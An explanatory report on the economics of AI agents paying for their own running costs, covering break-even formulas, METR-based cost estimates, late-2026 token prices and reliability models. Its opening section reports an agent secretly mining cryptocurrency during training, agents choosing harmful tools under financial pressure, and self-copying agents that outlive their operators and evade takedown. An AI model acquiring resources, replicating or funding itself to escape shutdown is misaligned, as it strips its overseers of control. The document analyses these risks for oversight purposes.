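# Whether AI agents could earn more than the cost of running themselves

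## The break-even question and what an agent has to pay for

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out long tasks on a computer. The model gets a goal, writes a first step, such as opening a web page or running a program, then reads the result and writes the next step, continuing until it finishes or someone stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term only for systems that can plan, adapt when outcomes are uncertain, and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight.

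Each pass through the loop costs money. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it is usually an agent's largest running cost. Companies sell inference by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of a word long, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for that developer's strongest public model, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. An hour of an agent's time can still be cheap. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session on an older model, Claude Opus 5, which reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The tokens cost 62.5 cents and the hosting costs 8 cents, for a total of about 70 cents.

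A sponsor, meaning a person or company, typically pays an agent's running costs. A self-funding agent would pay them out of its own income.

### Why it matters who pays

A sponsored agent is easy to stop. The sponsor can shut down the process or revoke the credentials, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. But an agent that can earn money and spend it on computing may keep running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared.

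That matters most for misaligned agents, those that pursue aims their makers or users did not intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), losing control of AI would probably require systems that operate on their own for long periods and keep going despite attempts to shut them down. Such a system would have to buy or steal computing power. At least one agent has already tried to get resources without permission. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an Alibaba-affiliated team found an agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency during training. Having to cover its own costs may also make an agent behave worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt, and found that the pressure to recover losses could lead agents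 to choose different tools, often harmful ones.

An abandoned agent can be a nuisance without having bad aims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of agents that keeps running after its task ends, without anyone's authorisation, while its actions still trace back to the organisation that first deployed it. In the 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax explains how easily one could start. An agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, consists of about 50 kilobytes of text files plus software that anyone can download, so copying it to another server is trivial. The copy might run on free hosting for a while, but it would probably have to raise money eventually, so the essay lists cutting off its funds as one way to stop it.

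Some developers have built in this dependence deliberately. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes an open-source agent template called the Automaton, which checks its wallet, spends less when the balance runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues put the threshold for self-funding into one line. Over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, an agent funds itself when

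expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Revenue is all the money the agent takes in over the period. Inference is the cost of running the model, whether the agent buys tokens from a provider or rents chips to run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Tools are outside services that charge for use; a web search through Anthropic, for example, costs one cent. Cloud is the cost of renting a server to run the agent's loop and storage for its files. Transaction fees are the cost of moving cryptocurrency, which Qu and colleagues expect such agents to use because ordinary banks want a human customer. Retries are the tokens and tool calls used on failed attempts.

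The last term, which covers retries, can be a large share of the total cost. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds half the time, each success costs $4 on average, and half of that goes to retries. An unreliable agent can therefore lose money even when its tokens are very cheap. Anyone who applies the formula to real bills also has to avoid counting failed attempts twice, since a provider's invoice includes their tokens without listing them separately.

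"Expected" means averaged over good and bad luck, so an agent can be profitable on average and still be unable to pay this week's bill. *TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for financial contracts around AI services, points out that an agent may have to pay for inference before its customers pay, and that it cannot know what next month's inference will cost. An agent with a sound business can therefore run out of money in its first month unless it starts with a reserve.

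*Self-Sovereign Agent* places break-even at the second of four levels of independence. At level 1, the agent uses tools and may work for long stretches, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment. At level 2, it controls its own funds and meets the break-even condition, but it still depends on one host or one account, and whoever closes that account ends the agent, however much money it has. At level 3, it can rent new servers and move its keys, instructions and memory onto them, so copies of it survive as long as they are made faster than they are taken down. At level 4, it can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones when markets or platform rules shift. Levels 3 and 4 both assume that the agent has money, but money alone is not enough to reach them.

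### Revenue is not surplus

Reports of agents that make money usually give revenue. The agent's profit after inference costs is lower, and it would be lower still if the agent also had to pay for everything its sponsor gave it free: accounts in a human's name, starting money, and help with sales. Profit after all these costs comes closest to showing whether the agent could support itself without a sponsor.

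Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At the output price of Claude Fable 5.2, ten cents buys fewer than 2,000 words, and the agent must also pay for the text it reads and for a server. A cheaper model might well leave a profit, so revenue alone doesn't show whether the agent made money.

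Felix is a harder case. Nat Eliason set this agent up on OpenClaw in early 2026 and told it to build a company. *Full Tutorial* (Yang, 2026) reported that it took in $14,718 in three weeks from $1,000 of starting money. The Next New Thing, a newsletter, gives lifetime revenue of $177,417, nearly all of it from a guide, ready-made agent personas and an online marketplace. Felix very probably earned more than its inference cost. But according to the newsletter of the software firm Tenex, Eliason had supplied a Twitter account, a Stripe account for taking card payments and a business bank account, and had promised to remove anything that blocked the agent. He also explained the project on Yang's podcast, publicity that an unknown agent would struggle to get. Nobody has estimated what this help was worth, so the surplus Felix would have earned without it is unknown.

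Organised trials contain the same subsidy. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each ran five real businesses, and the organisers gave every business $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Faisal also points to the cost of finding customers, which has no term of its own in the break-even condition and can exceed the cost of serving them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lost an average of $89 per business and spent $65 per business on advertising.

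### Agent-hours and work-hours

People discussing this subject sometimes confuse agent-hours with work-hours. An agent-hour is one hour of clock time with an agent running. A work-hour is the amount of work a skilled human does in an hour, however long the agent takes to do it. An agent might complete ten work-hours in one agent-hour, or run all night and produce nothing anyone would buy.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them running for 72 hours. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours at a stretch. Together they earned nothing and used around $2,800 of inference.

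Customers pay for the results of work-hours, while an agent's bills grow with its agent-hours and tokens. Qu and colleagues mention MiniMax M2.5, a model whose developer reports a running cost of about a dollar an hour. The large gap between that figure and a freelancer's hourly rate is the agent's margin only if each agent-hour yields about one work-hour and somebody buys it.

### An illustrative budget

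The illustrative figures below are for an agent that runs around the clock at the pace of Anthropic's example session. The first three follow from Anthropic's list prices, and the last two are assumptions.

| Cost | Per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $15.00 | 24 hours at 62.5 cents |
| Tools | $1.00 | 100 web searches |
| Cloud | $1.92 | 24 hours at 8 cents |
| Transaction fees | $0.08 | assumed |
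| Retries | $2.00 | assumed |
| Total | $20.00 | |

The agent costs $140 a week to run. One $50 job a week leaves it $90 short, so a sponsor must cover nearly two thirds of its costs. Three such jobs bring in $150, for a weekly profit of $10.

That surplus is small. If clients refuse to pay for one job in ten, expected income drops to $135 and the agent is below break-even again. If the first payment arrives after two weeks, the agent needs $280 to cover its costs until then. If its sponsor spends one hour a week on it, and that hour is worth $25, the surplus becomes a weekly loss of $15.

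Breaking even is much easier if the agent runs only when it has work. Anthropic does not charge for hosting while a session is idle, and an idle model uses no tokens. At the same rate of about 83 cents an hour, a job that took ten agent-hours would cost a little over $8, so if that job paid $50, the agent would make about $42. The agent would still have to find the job cheaply, and the sleeping agents at Bottleneck Labs did not find any.

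Real bills vary widely around $20. Inference in that trial cost about $133 per agent per day, averaged over seven agents and three days. The blog samiopenlife, written in the voice of an agent, reports spending $2,370 over 79 days, or $30 a day, and earning $50 in that time. This is one unaudited anecdote, but it suggests that the illustrative budget is modest.

### Four views of the answer

Qu and colleagues argue that self-funding agents are possible in the near term because most of the parts exist: wallets controlled by whoever holds the key, sellers of inference and servers that accept cryptocurrency, and online work that agents can already do. They also require less of an agent than critics tend to, since they think profits from one narrow line of work, or from an occasional good spell, would be enough. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that agents should compete well on any task they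 can do because they can afford to work for much less than a human.

Sceptics answer that costs or unreliability still prevent it. All 15 businesses in the Andon Labs trial lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and they made only 12 sales in total. Qu and colleagues accept this objection for the near term, citing a 2.5% success rate for leading agents on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that agents could not yet operate by themselves for long periods, but Anthropic now describes Fable 5.2 as able to run loosely defined engineering work for days. The sceptical case therefore rests more than before on the difficulty of selling, and less on the difficulty of doing the work.

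Others see identity as the obstacle. An agent whose work is worth more than its tokens cost may still be unable to open the accounts it needs to get paid or buy computing. Providers often run identity checks, which require proof that a legal person is behind an account. The International AI Safety Report found that models could not reliably pass such checks to obtain cloud computing. In *How an AI Agent Is Bootstrapping a SaaS*, another first-person account by a self-described agent, klaud-0x says it cannot use Stripe, freelance platforms or banks. Its owner was paying $110 a month for it, and it had no revenue. If this view is right, cheaper tokens will not help much, and an agent would gain more from a human who lets it use their name than from a better model.

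On the fourth view, agents will get past all of this, but competition will remove the surplus, because a copy of an agent can do any work the original can do profitably. Qu and colleagues expect cheap copying to push down wages for human freelancers, especially in entry-level and mid-level remote programming. Agents would face the same pressure and underbid one another until a job paid little more than the cost of the computing it used. In the budget above, if the price of a job fell from $50 to $47, nearly all of the $10 weekly surplus would disappear. The agent could keep running, but it would have almost nothing to put towards a copy.

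## Measured costs of running an agent

The $20 daily budget gives a cost per agent-hour, but an agent's prospects depend more on its cost per work-hour. Two analysts have estimated the cost per work-hour using test results from the same organisation, and for some models their estimates differ more than fiftyfold.

The results come from METR, a non-profit that gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled humans need for the same tasks. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take an engineer two hours, however long the model itself needs. Horizons have grown exponentially for years, but METR tries to measure the best a model can do at any price, so longer horizons might partly reflect higher spending.

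### Ord's reading of METR's chart

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much AI agents cost to run in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of the horizon. If agents could do tasks three times as long each year for three times the money, the hourly cost would stay the same. If costs grew faster than horizons, each new model would be more capable than the last but more expensive relative to a human.

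METR's total spending could not answer the question, because METR keeps running each model until more money stops helping, and sometimes goes far beyond that point. Ord turned to a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. The chart plots each model's time horizon against the money it could spend per task, with both axes on logarithmic scales. If H(c) is the horizon a model reaches with a budget of c dollars per task, its hourly cost is

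h = c / H(c)

Taking logarithms gives log H = log c − log h, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line of slope 1, and cheaper lines lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touched the curve. He calls the point where they touch, which has the lowest hourly cost, the sweet spot. Past it, a 10% bigger budget lengthens the horizon by less than 10%, so the hourly cost rises. He also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to one tenth and a 10% bigger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admits that one tenth is arbitrary, but he needed a cut-off because METR had run some models much further into the flat part of the curve than others.

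On this chart, a human software engineer cost at least $120 per work-hour. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents per work-hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Costs were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4 cost $13 per work-hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 per work-hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time, o3 cost $350 per work-hour, nearly three times as much as the human.

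Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the cheapest point and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he expected practical uses of agents to fall increasingly far behind METR's headline trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered only a few models and that he had neither fitted trend lines nor plotted cost against release date. He also suspected that the costs for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an older model. Such an error would affect the $350 figure and possibly much of the upward trend, since the models at the expensive end of the chart were OpenAI's.

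### What successful runs cost

In 2026, an analyst commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* linked a study of the same question that used METR's records of individual runs. For each run that solved its task, the analyst estimated the inference cost from the number of tokens and the model's price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, then divided it by the human cost of the same task. The analyst then found each model's median cost ratio across successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its time horizon.

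For the frontier models of early 2026, the median ratio of agent cost to human cost was about 3%, or $3.60 for work that takes a human an hour at Ord's rate of $120. The ratio showed no upward trend as the models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. The cost of a typical task rose over the period, but the tasks were also longer, and longer tasks cost more when humans do them too.

The study also tested what happens under a spending cap. The analyst fitted one curve for the chance that a model passes a task of a given length, and another for the chance that a passing run costs less than some fraction of the human price. The two multiply:

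P(pass and affordable) = P(pass) × P(affordable, given a pass)

A model's affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least one half. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. The tighter caps ruled out some models and somewhat shortened the horizons of the rest.

The two analysts' hourly costs differ so widely because Ord divides the budget a model must be allowed per task by the number of hours, while the reply divides what the model actually spent, which is usually far less. The budget has to be high because METR estimates the 50% horizon by fitting a curve through tasks of every length, so successes on tasks much longer than the horizon raise the estimate. A model can only get those successes if its budget covers the longest and most expensive runs. Ord's method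 therefore divides the cost of roughly a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon between one and two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29. Across the models in the study, Ord's method implied between $5 and $59 per work-hour, which was 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs. An error that varies this much between models could also produce a trend where none exists.

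The reply is convincing about the typical run, but Ord's figure is still useful to an agent that has to decide how much to risk on a job without knowing how hard it will be. An agent with $20 in its wallet cannot rely on the median. It can abandon a run that gets too expensive, but by then it has spent the money and has nothing to sell.

Counting only successful runs may leave out some costs. When the analyst included failures, the medians rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but barely moved for most other models. Even if failed attempts doubled the cost of each success, 3% would become only 6%. A bigger concern is that models may succeed mainly on tasks that are unusually cheap for their length, in which case the 3% would apply only to the easy part of the work. The analyst accepts this and relies more on the trend than on the level, noting that ratios also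 stay well below 1 at the 80% horizon, where models pass most of the tasks. METR's tasks also come with a way to score the answer, which a client's job often lacks, so an agent with paying clients may not learn that it has failed until a client refuses to pay.

The 3% is probably too high because the analyst assumed that the model read as many tokens as it wrote. METR's records give only one token count per run, which doesn't separate the two. In Anthropic's example session, the model reads more than three times as much as it writes. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, an even split costs $24 per million tokens, while the session's mix costs about $15.

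### Costs outside the token bill

Both analyses count only inference costs. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. This task has other large costs besides inference. Interviews with two prolific contestants suggested that humans needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents from an already highly optimised starting point and looked for the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget.

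The crossover came somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. When METR checked the final programs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found that their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5% respectively, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In most runs, computing time for experiments, rather than tokens, made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less, but doubts that this would have changed the crossover much.

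The exact range is probably out of date. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and developers have since replaced all three. The pattern may last longer. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then stall, while humans keep improving their results, and running the same agent twice does not double the gain. If paid work follows that pattern, an agent will do better with many small jobs than with one large contract.

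In a separate July review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) recommends counting every cost, whether or not it is inference. For a self-funding agent, those costs include finding work. METR gives its agents each task with instructions and the necessary files, so they don't have to compete for it. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 spends 8 cents to read 5,000 tokens of a job listing and write a 1,000-token proposal. If one proposal in 50 wins, the agent spends $4 on proposals for each job it gets, which is more than the $3.60 of inference needed to do a one-hour job at 3% of human cost. These inputs are guesses, and an agent that was better at selling would need fewer proposals. Still, an agent that completes METR's tasks for a few dollars can lose money on the same kind of work when it has to find the client.

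### Token prices in late 2026

Token prices have also changed considerably since both analyses. Most of the prices below come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models. The price of GPT-6 Luna comes from a slightly earlier OpenAI list. Prices are per million tokens, and the last column shows what the hour in Anthropic's example (50,000 tokens read and 15,000 written) would cost without caching.

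| Model | Reading | Reading from cache | Writing | Example hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | $1.32 | $0.13 | $3.96 | $0.13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | $0.09 |
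| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

The same hour of agent work costs 80 times as much on the most expensive models as on the cheapest. Models need different numbers of tokens and attempts to do the same job, so the cheapest model is not necessarily 80 times better value. OpenAI, for instance, says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

The cache price matters more to agents than to most users. At each step, an agent normally sends the model the whole record of the job so far, most of which the model has already processed. A provider can store that processed text and charge much less to reuse it. An agent that makes 50 passes over a record averaging 100,000 tokens reads 5 million tokens, which on Fable 5.2 costs $40 at the full price and $1 at the cache price. Storage can add to the bill. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens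 to store text for 30 minutes and $20 to store it for 12 hours. An agent that waits overnight for a client's reply must either pay the higher storage rate or read everything again at full price.

Agents that can wait can also save money with OpenAI's background requests, which cost 40% less on some models but may take up to eight hours each. This works well for independent requests, such as 1,000 product descriptions, but badly for an agent's loop, where each step needs the result of the one before. A 50-step job could take more than two weeks.

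With the cheapest models, inference is no longer the main expense. OpenAI rents a small container, an isolated workspace where an agent can run programs, for 3 cents per 20 minutes. This comes to 9 cents an hour, about seven times the cost of GPT-6 Luna's tokens in the example hour. An agent already using a very cheap model would therefore gain little from a further fall in token prices.

### The price of a fixed ability and the price of the newest model

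Ord expects inference bills to stay high because he thinks reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers have made much of their recent progress with this method, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. They can spread the cost of training over all their customers, but each customer pays for the longer outputs every time.

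In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, accepts that harder tasks take more tokens but disputes how long the cost lasts. Ord's chart includes only models that were among the best available at release, so it cannot show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but the cost of reaching that score still fell to about a third in eight months.

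Epoch AI roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The FrontierMath example, extrapolated to a full year, gives a factor of about 5. An earlier Epoch AI study of benchmark results up to early 2025 found much faster declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI now treats those figures with caution because they leave out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The newer estimate also has a weakness, because developers often make small models cheap by training them to imitate large ones. Such models tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, which an agent looking for odd jobs online will often encounter.

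The price of the newest model has not fallen steadily. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut its cheapest model by 80% in the summer of 2026, from $1 to 20 cents per million tokens read, but left its flagship at $5. OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and lowered the price to $8 with GPT-6.2. Its best model now costs 60% more per token than in the summer, while its cheapest costs half as much as it did after the summer cut. Anthropic kept its flagship price at $10 through the September release of Fable 5.1, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, and cut it with Fable 5.2.

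*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar split over a longer period. It fits an exponential decline to each of three price classes, using 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, though these fits were loose, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation. The fit for flagships explained only 3%, so their prices showed no steady trend.

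A price that halves every 1.10 years falls by about 47% a year, far less than Epoch AI's factor of 5 to 10. The two results are compatible because Du sorts models by price rather than capability. Du's numbers track what sellers charge for a cheap model, and this year's cheap model is much better than last year's. An agent that sticks to a job it can already do should therefore see its costs fall at roughly Epoch AI's rate, if it keeps switching to newer and cheaper models. An agent whose job always requires the best model available does not see its costs fall at that rate.

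*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, Fortune, 2026) reports a third measure, based on invoices from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. American businesses on Ramp paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a drop of 41%. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the drop partly to price cuts and partly to customers moving to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. The 41% drop therefore doesn't measure how much the price of any particular model fell, but it suggests that many businesses, which are free to choose, find mid-range models good enough for much of their work.

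Some of the low prices are also temporary. Google charged half price for Gemini 4 Carbon until the end of November, so the $4 in the table is double what customers paid a few days earlier. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027. In August, Anthropic cancelled a price rise it had scheduled for Claude Sonnet 5, but an agent that breaks even at an introductory price may have only a few weeks to find another model.

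### Buying tokens or renting chips

An agent can avoid token sellers altogether by renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and running an open-weight model on them. No provider can then raise its token price, read its requests or withdraw its model, although whoever rents out the chips can still switch them off. Whether this saves money depends on three quantities:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × R / (3,600 × T × U)

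R is the rent per hour for all the chips, T is the total number of tokens they read and write per second at full load, and U is the share of that capacity the renter uses. The 3,600 converts hours into seconds.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful test case because anyone can download it or pay a host by the token to run it. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, lists it at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. All 1.6 trillion have to be held in memory. At one byte each, they take up 1,600 gigabytes, which would fill 20 Nvidia H100 chips of 80 gigabytes each and leave no room for the text the model is working on.

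For illustration, assume each chip rents for $3 an hour and the whole set processes 10,000 tokens per second at full load. R is then $60, and the set can process 36 million tokens an hour.

| Share of capacity used | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.67 |
| 50% | $3.33 |
| 10% | $16.67 |
| One agent (0.18%) | $923 |

Doubleword's price for the same model averages $1.93 per million tokens for the example session's mix of reading and writing. On these assumptions, renting the chips is cheaper only if they are more than 86% busy. A single agent working at the session's pace uses 65,000 tokens an hour, which would keep the chips less than 1% busy. It would pay $60 an hour in rent for tokens that Doubleword sells for 13 cents. About 480 such agents would have to share the chips before renting became cheaper.

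Speed is the least certain of these inputs. A specialist host can probably get several times as many tokens from the same chips by processing many customers' requests together, which helps explain how it can sell tokens so cheaply. If a renter could match 40,000 tokens per second, the chips would need to be only about 22% busy, but that would still take the work of around 480 agents. Cost is also proportional to rent. At 10,000 tokens per second, an increase from $3 to $3.60 per chip would raise the cost to $2.00 even at full use, and renting would no longer be cheaper.

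Token prices can fall without chip rents falling. Du attributed nearly all of the decline in token prices up to March 2026 to better software and model design. Hardware contributed −0.9%, meaning that it pushed costs up very slightly. A renter can adopt better software but still pays the market rent for the chips.

Renting hardware would be too expensive for a lone agent even with a smaller model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, would fit on four H100s, which would cost $12 an hour at the assumed rent. CloudZero lists the model's tokens at 14 cents per million read and 28 cents per million written, so buying the tokens for the example hour would cost about one cent. Even for a model small enough to fit on a single chip, the rent would be $72 a day whether or not the agent had any work, more than three times the $20 budget.

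## Models of reliability and the cheapest model that could pay its way

At late-2026 prices, an hour of agent work can cost as little as one cent. But an agent on a very cheap model still loses money if it rarely finishes a job, so it has to weigh the price of each attempt against its chance of success.

### Cost per success

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success:

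cost per success = c / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure for language models. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success, however cheap its tokens are.

Suppose a cheap model costs 20 cents per attempt and a strong one costs $5. On a hard task, the cheap model succeeds 1% of the time and the strong one 50%. A success then costs, on average, $20 with the cheap model and $10 with the strong one. On an easy task, with success rates of 60% and 95%, a success costs an average of 33 cents with the cheap model and $5.26 with the strong one.

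Erol and colleagues found the same reversal among ten models from 2024 and early 2025. They calculated the cost of a correct answer, assuming a human expert would take over any problem the expert could solve more cheaply. For two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 0.005 cents per correct answer and OpenAI's o1 cost 1.9 cents. For problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, the average cost was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, presumably almost all of it the expert's fee, and $2.03 with o3-mini. Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer rarely improved results enough to justify the extra cost. However, the models were answering exam-style questions, not working as agents.

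The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false for agents. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that tries each job once and moves on still pays c/p per success on average. But an agent that keeps retrying a failed job could spend all its money on a job it will never finish.

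### When a failure costs more than the attempt

A failed job can also bring a refund, a bad review or a ban from the platform. If a job pays v and each failure costs f, the expected profit from one attempt is

pv − (1 − p)f − c

If the easy task above pays $20 and failures cost nothing beyond the attempt, the cheap model earns an average of $11.80 per job and the strong one earns $14.00. If each failure costs a further $50, the cheap model loses an average of $8.20 per job, while the strong one still earns $11.50.

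Cheaper tokens would not rescue the cheap model. Rearranging the formula gives the success rate an agent needs:

p > (f + c) / (v + f)

With $20 jobs and $50 losses, even a free model would have to succeed more than 71% of the time.

Although the strong model cost 16 times as much per success as the cheap one, it earned more per job even when failures were free, because the agent had only one attempt at each job. With an endless supply of $20 jobs, the cheap model would be the better choice, since it would net $19.67 per success, compared with $14.74 for the strong model. When jobs are scarce, each failure uses up one that the strong model would probably have completed.

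The cost of finding work has a similar effect. If an agent spends *a* dollars to win each job, its cost per success rises to (*c* + *a*)/*p*. In this example, the strong model becomes cheaper per success once *a* exceeds about $8, twice the $4 assumed for proposals in the earlier illustration.

### The half-life model

Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer. The simplest account of this comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, who noticed that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need. If t is the length of a task in human time and T is the agent's 50% time horizon, the chance of success is

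S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks and a sixteenth of four-day tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The half-life model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons that were a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons, so agents were somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the model implies.

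To turn the curve into money, let w be the pay per work-hour and let c now be the agent's cost per work-hour. The client pays only for success, and a failed attempt costs the agent as much as a successful one. The expected profit on a task of length t is then

wt × 2^(−t/T) − ct

This is positive as long as 2^(t/T) is less than w/c, so the longest profitable task is

T × log₂(w/c)

In the study of METR's successful runs, inference cost about 3% as much as human labor, so the ratio of human to agent cost, w/c, is about 33. The base-2 logarithm of 33 is 5.04, so the agent can profitably take tasks up to about five times as long as its horizon, T. Cutting the price of its tokens tenfold would raise that limit by 3.3 horizons, and doubling T would double it.

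An agent's reach grows more from switching to newer models than from a fall in the price of its current one. If that price falls tenfold in a year, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for a fixed level of ability, the agent's reach rises from 5.0 to 8.4 horizons. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizons of new models have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is a factor of about seven per year. If the agent instead keeps switching to new models at the same price per work-hour, its reach after a year is about 36 of its original horizons.

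An agent taking jobs five horizons long would only break even, and it would fail 97% of them. On these assumptions, profit per job peaks at about 1.3 horizons, where the agent succeeds 40% of the time.

### Other curves through the same data

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another analyst's argument for a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k:

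S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k = 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer AI models had longer horizons but nearly the same k.

The longest profitable task becomes T × (log₂(w/c))^(1/k), which is almost 15 times the horizon at k = 0.6. But the same curve gives lower reliability on short tasks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is 99% reliable on tasks of about ten minutes under the half-life model, but only on tasks of about 40 seconds at k = 0.6.

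*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a third model, which treats each attempt as a match between agent and task, with the task's length acting like a chess rating. In its simplest form, an agent with horizon T has a T/(T + t) chance of completing a task of length t. The longest profitable task is then 32 horizons, more than six times the half-life model's limit.

The data cannot show which curve is right, because the curves differ mostly at success rates too high or too low to measure well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. For an agent with clients, though, the choice of curve matters much less once failures carry a penalty. The table keeps w/c at 33 and expresses the loss from each failure as a share of what the job pays.

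| Loss per failure | Success rate needed | Reach, half-life | Reach, Weibull (k = 0.6) | Reach, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5.0 horizons | 14.8 | 32 |
| 10% of pay | 12% | 3.1 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 50% of pay | 35% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 100% of pay | 52% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
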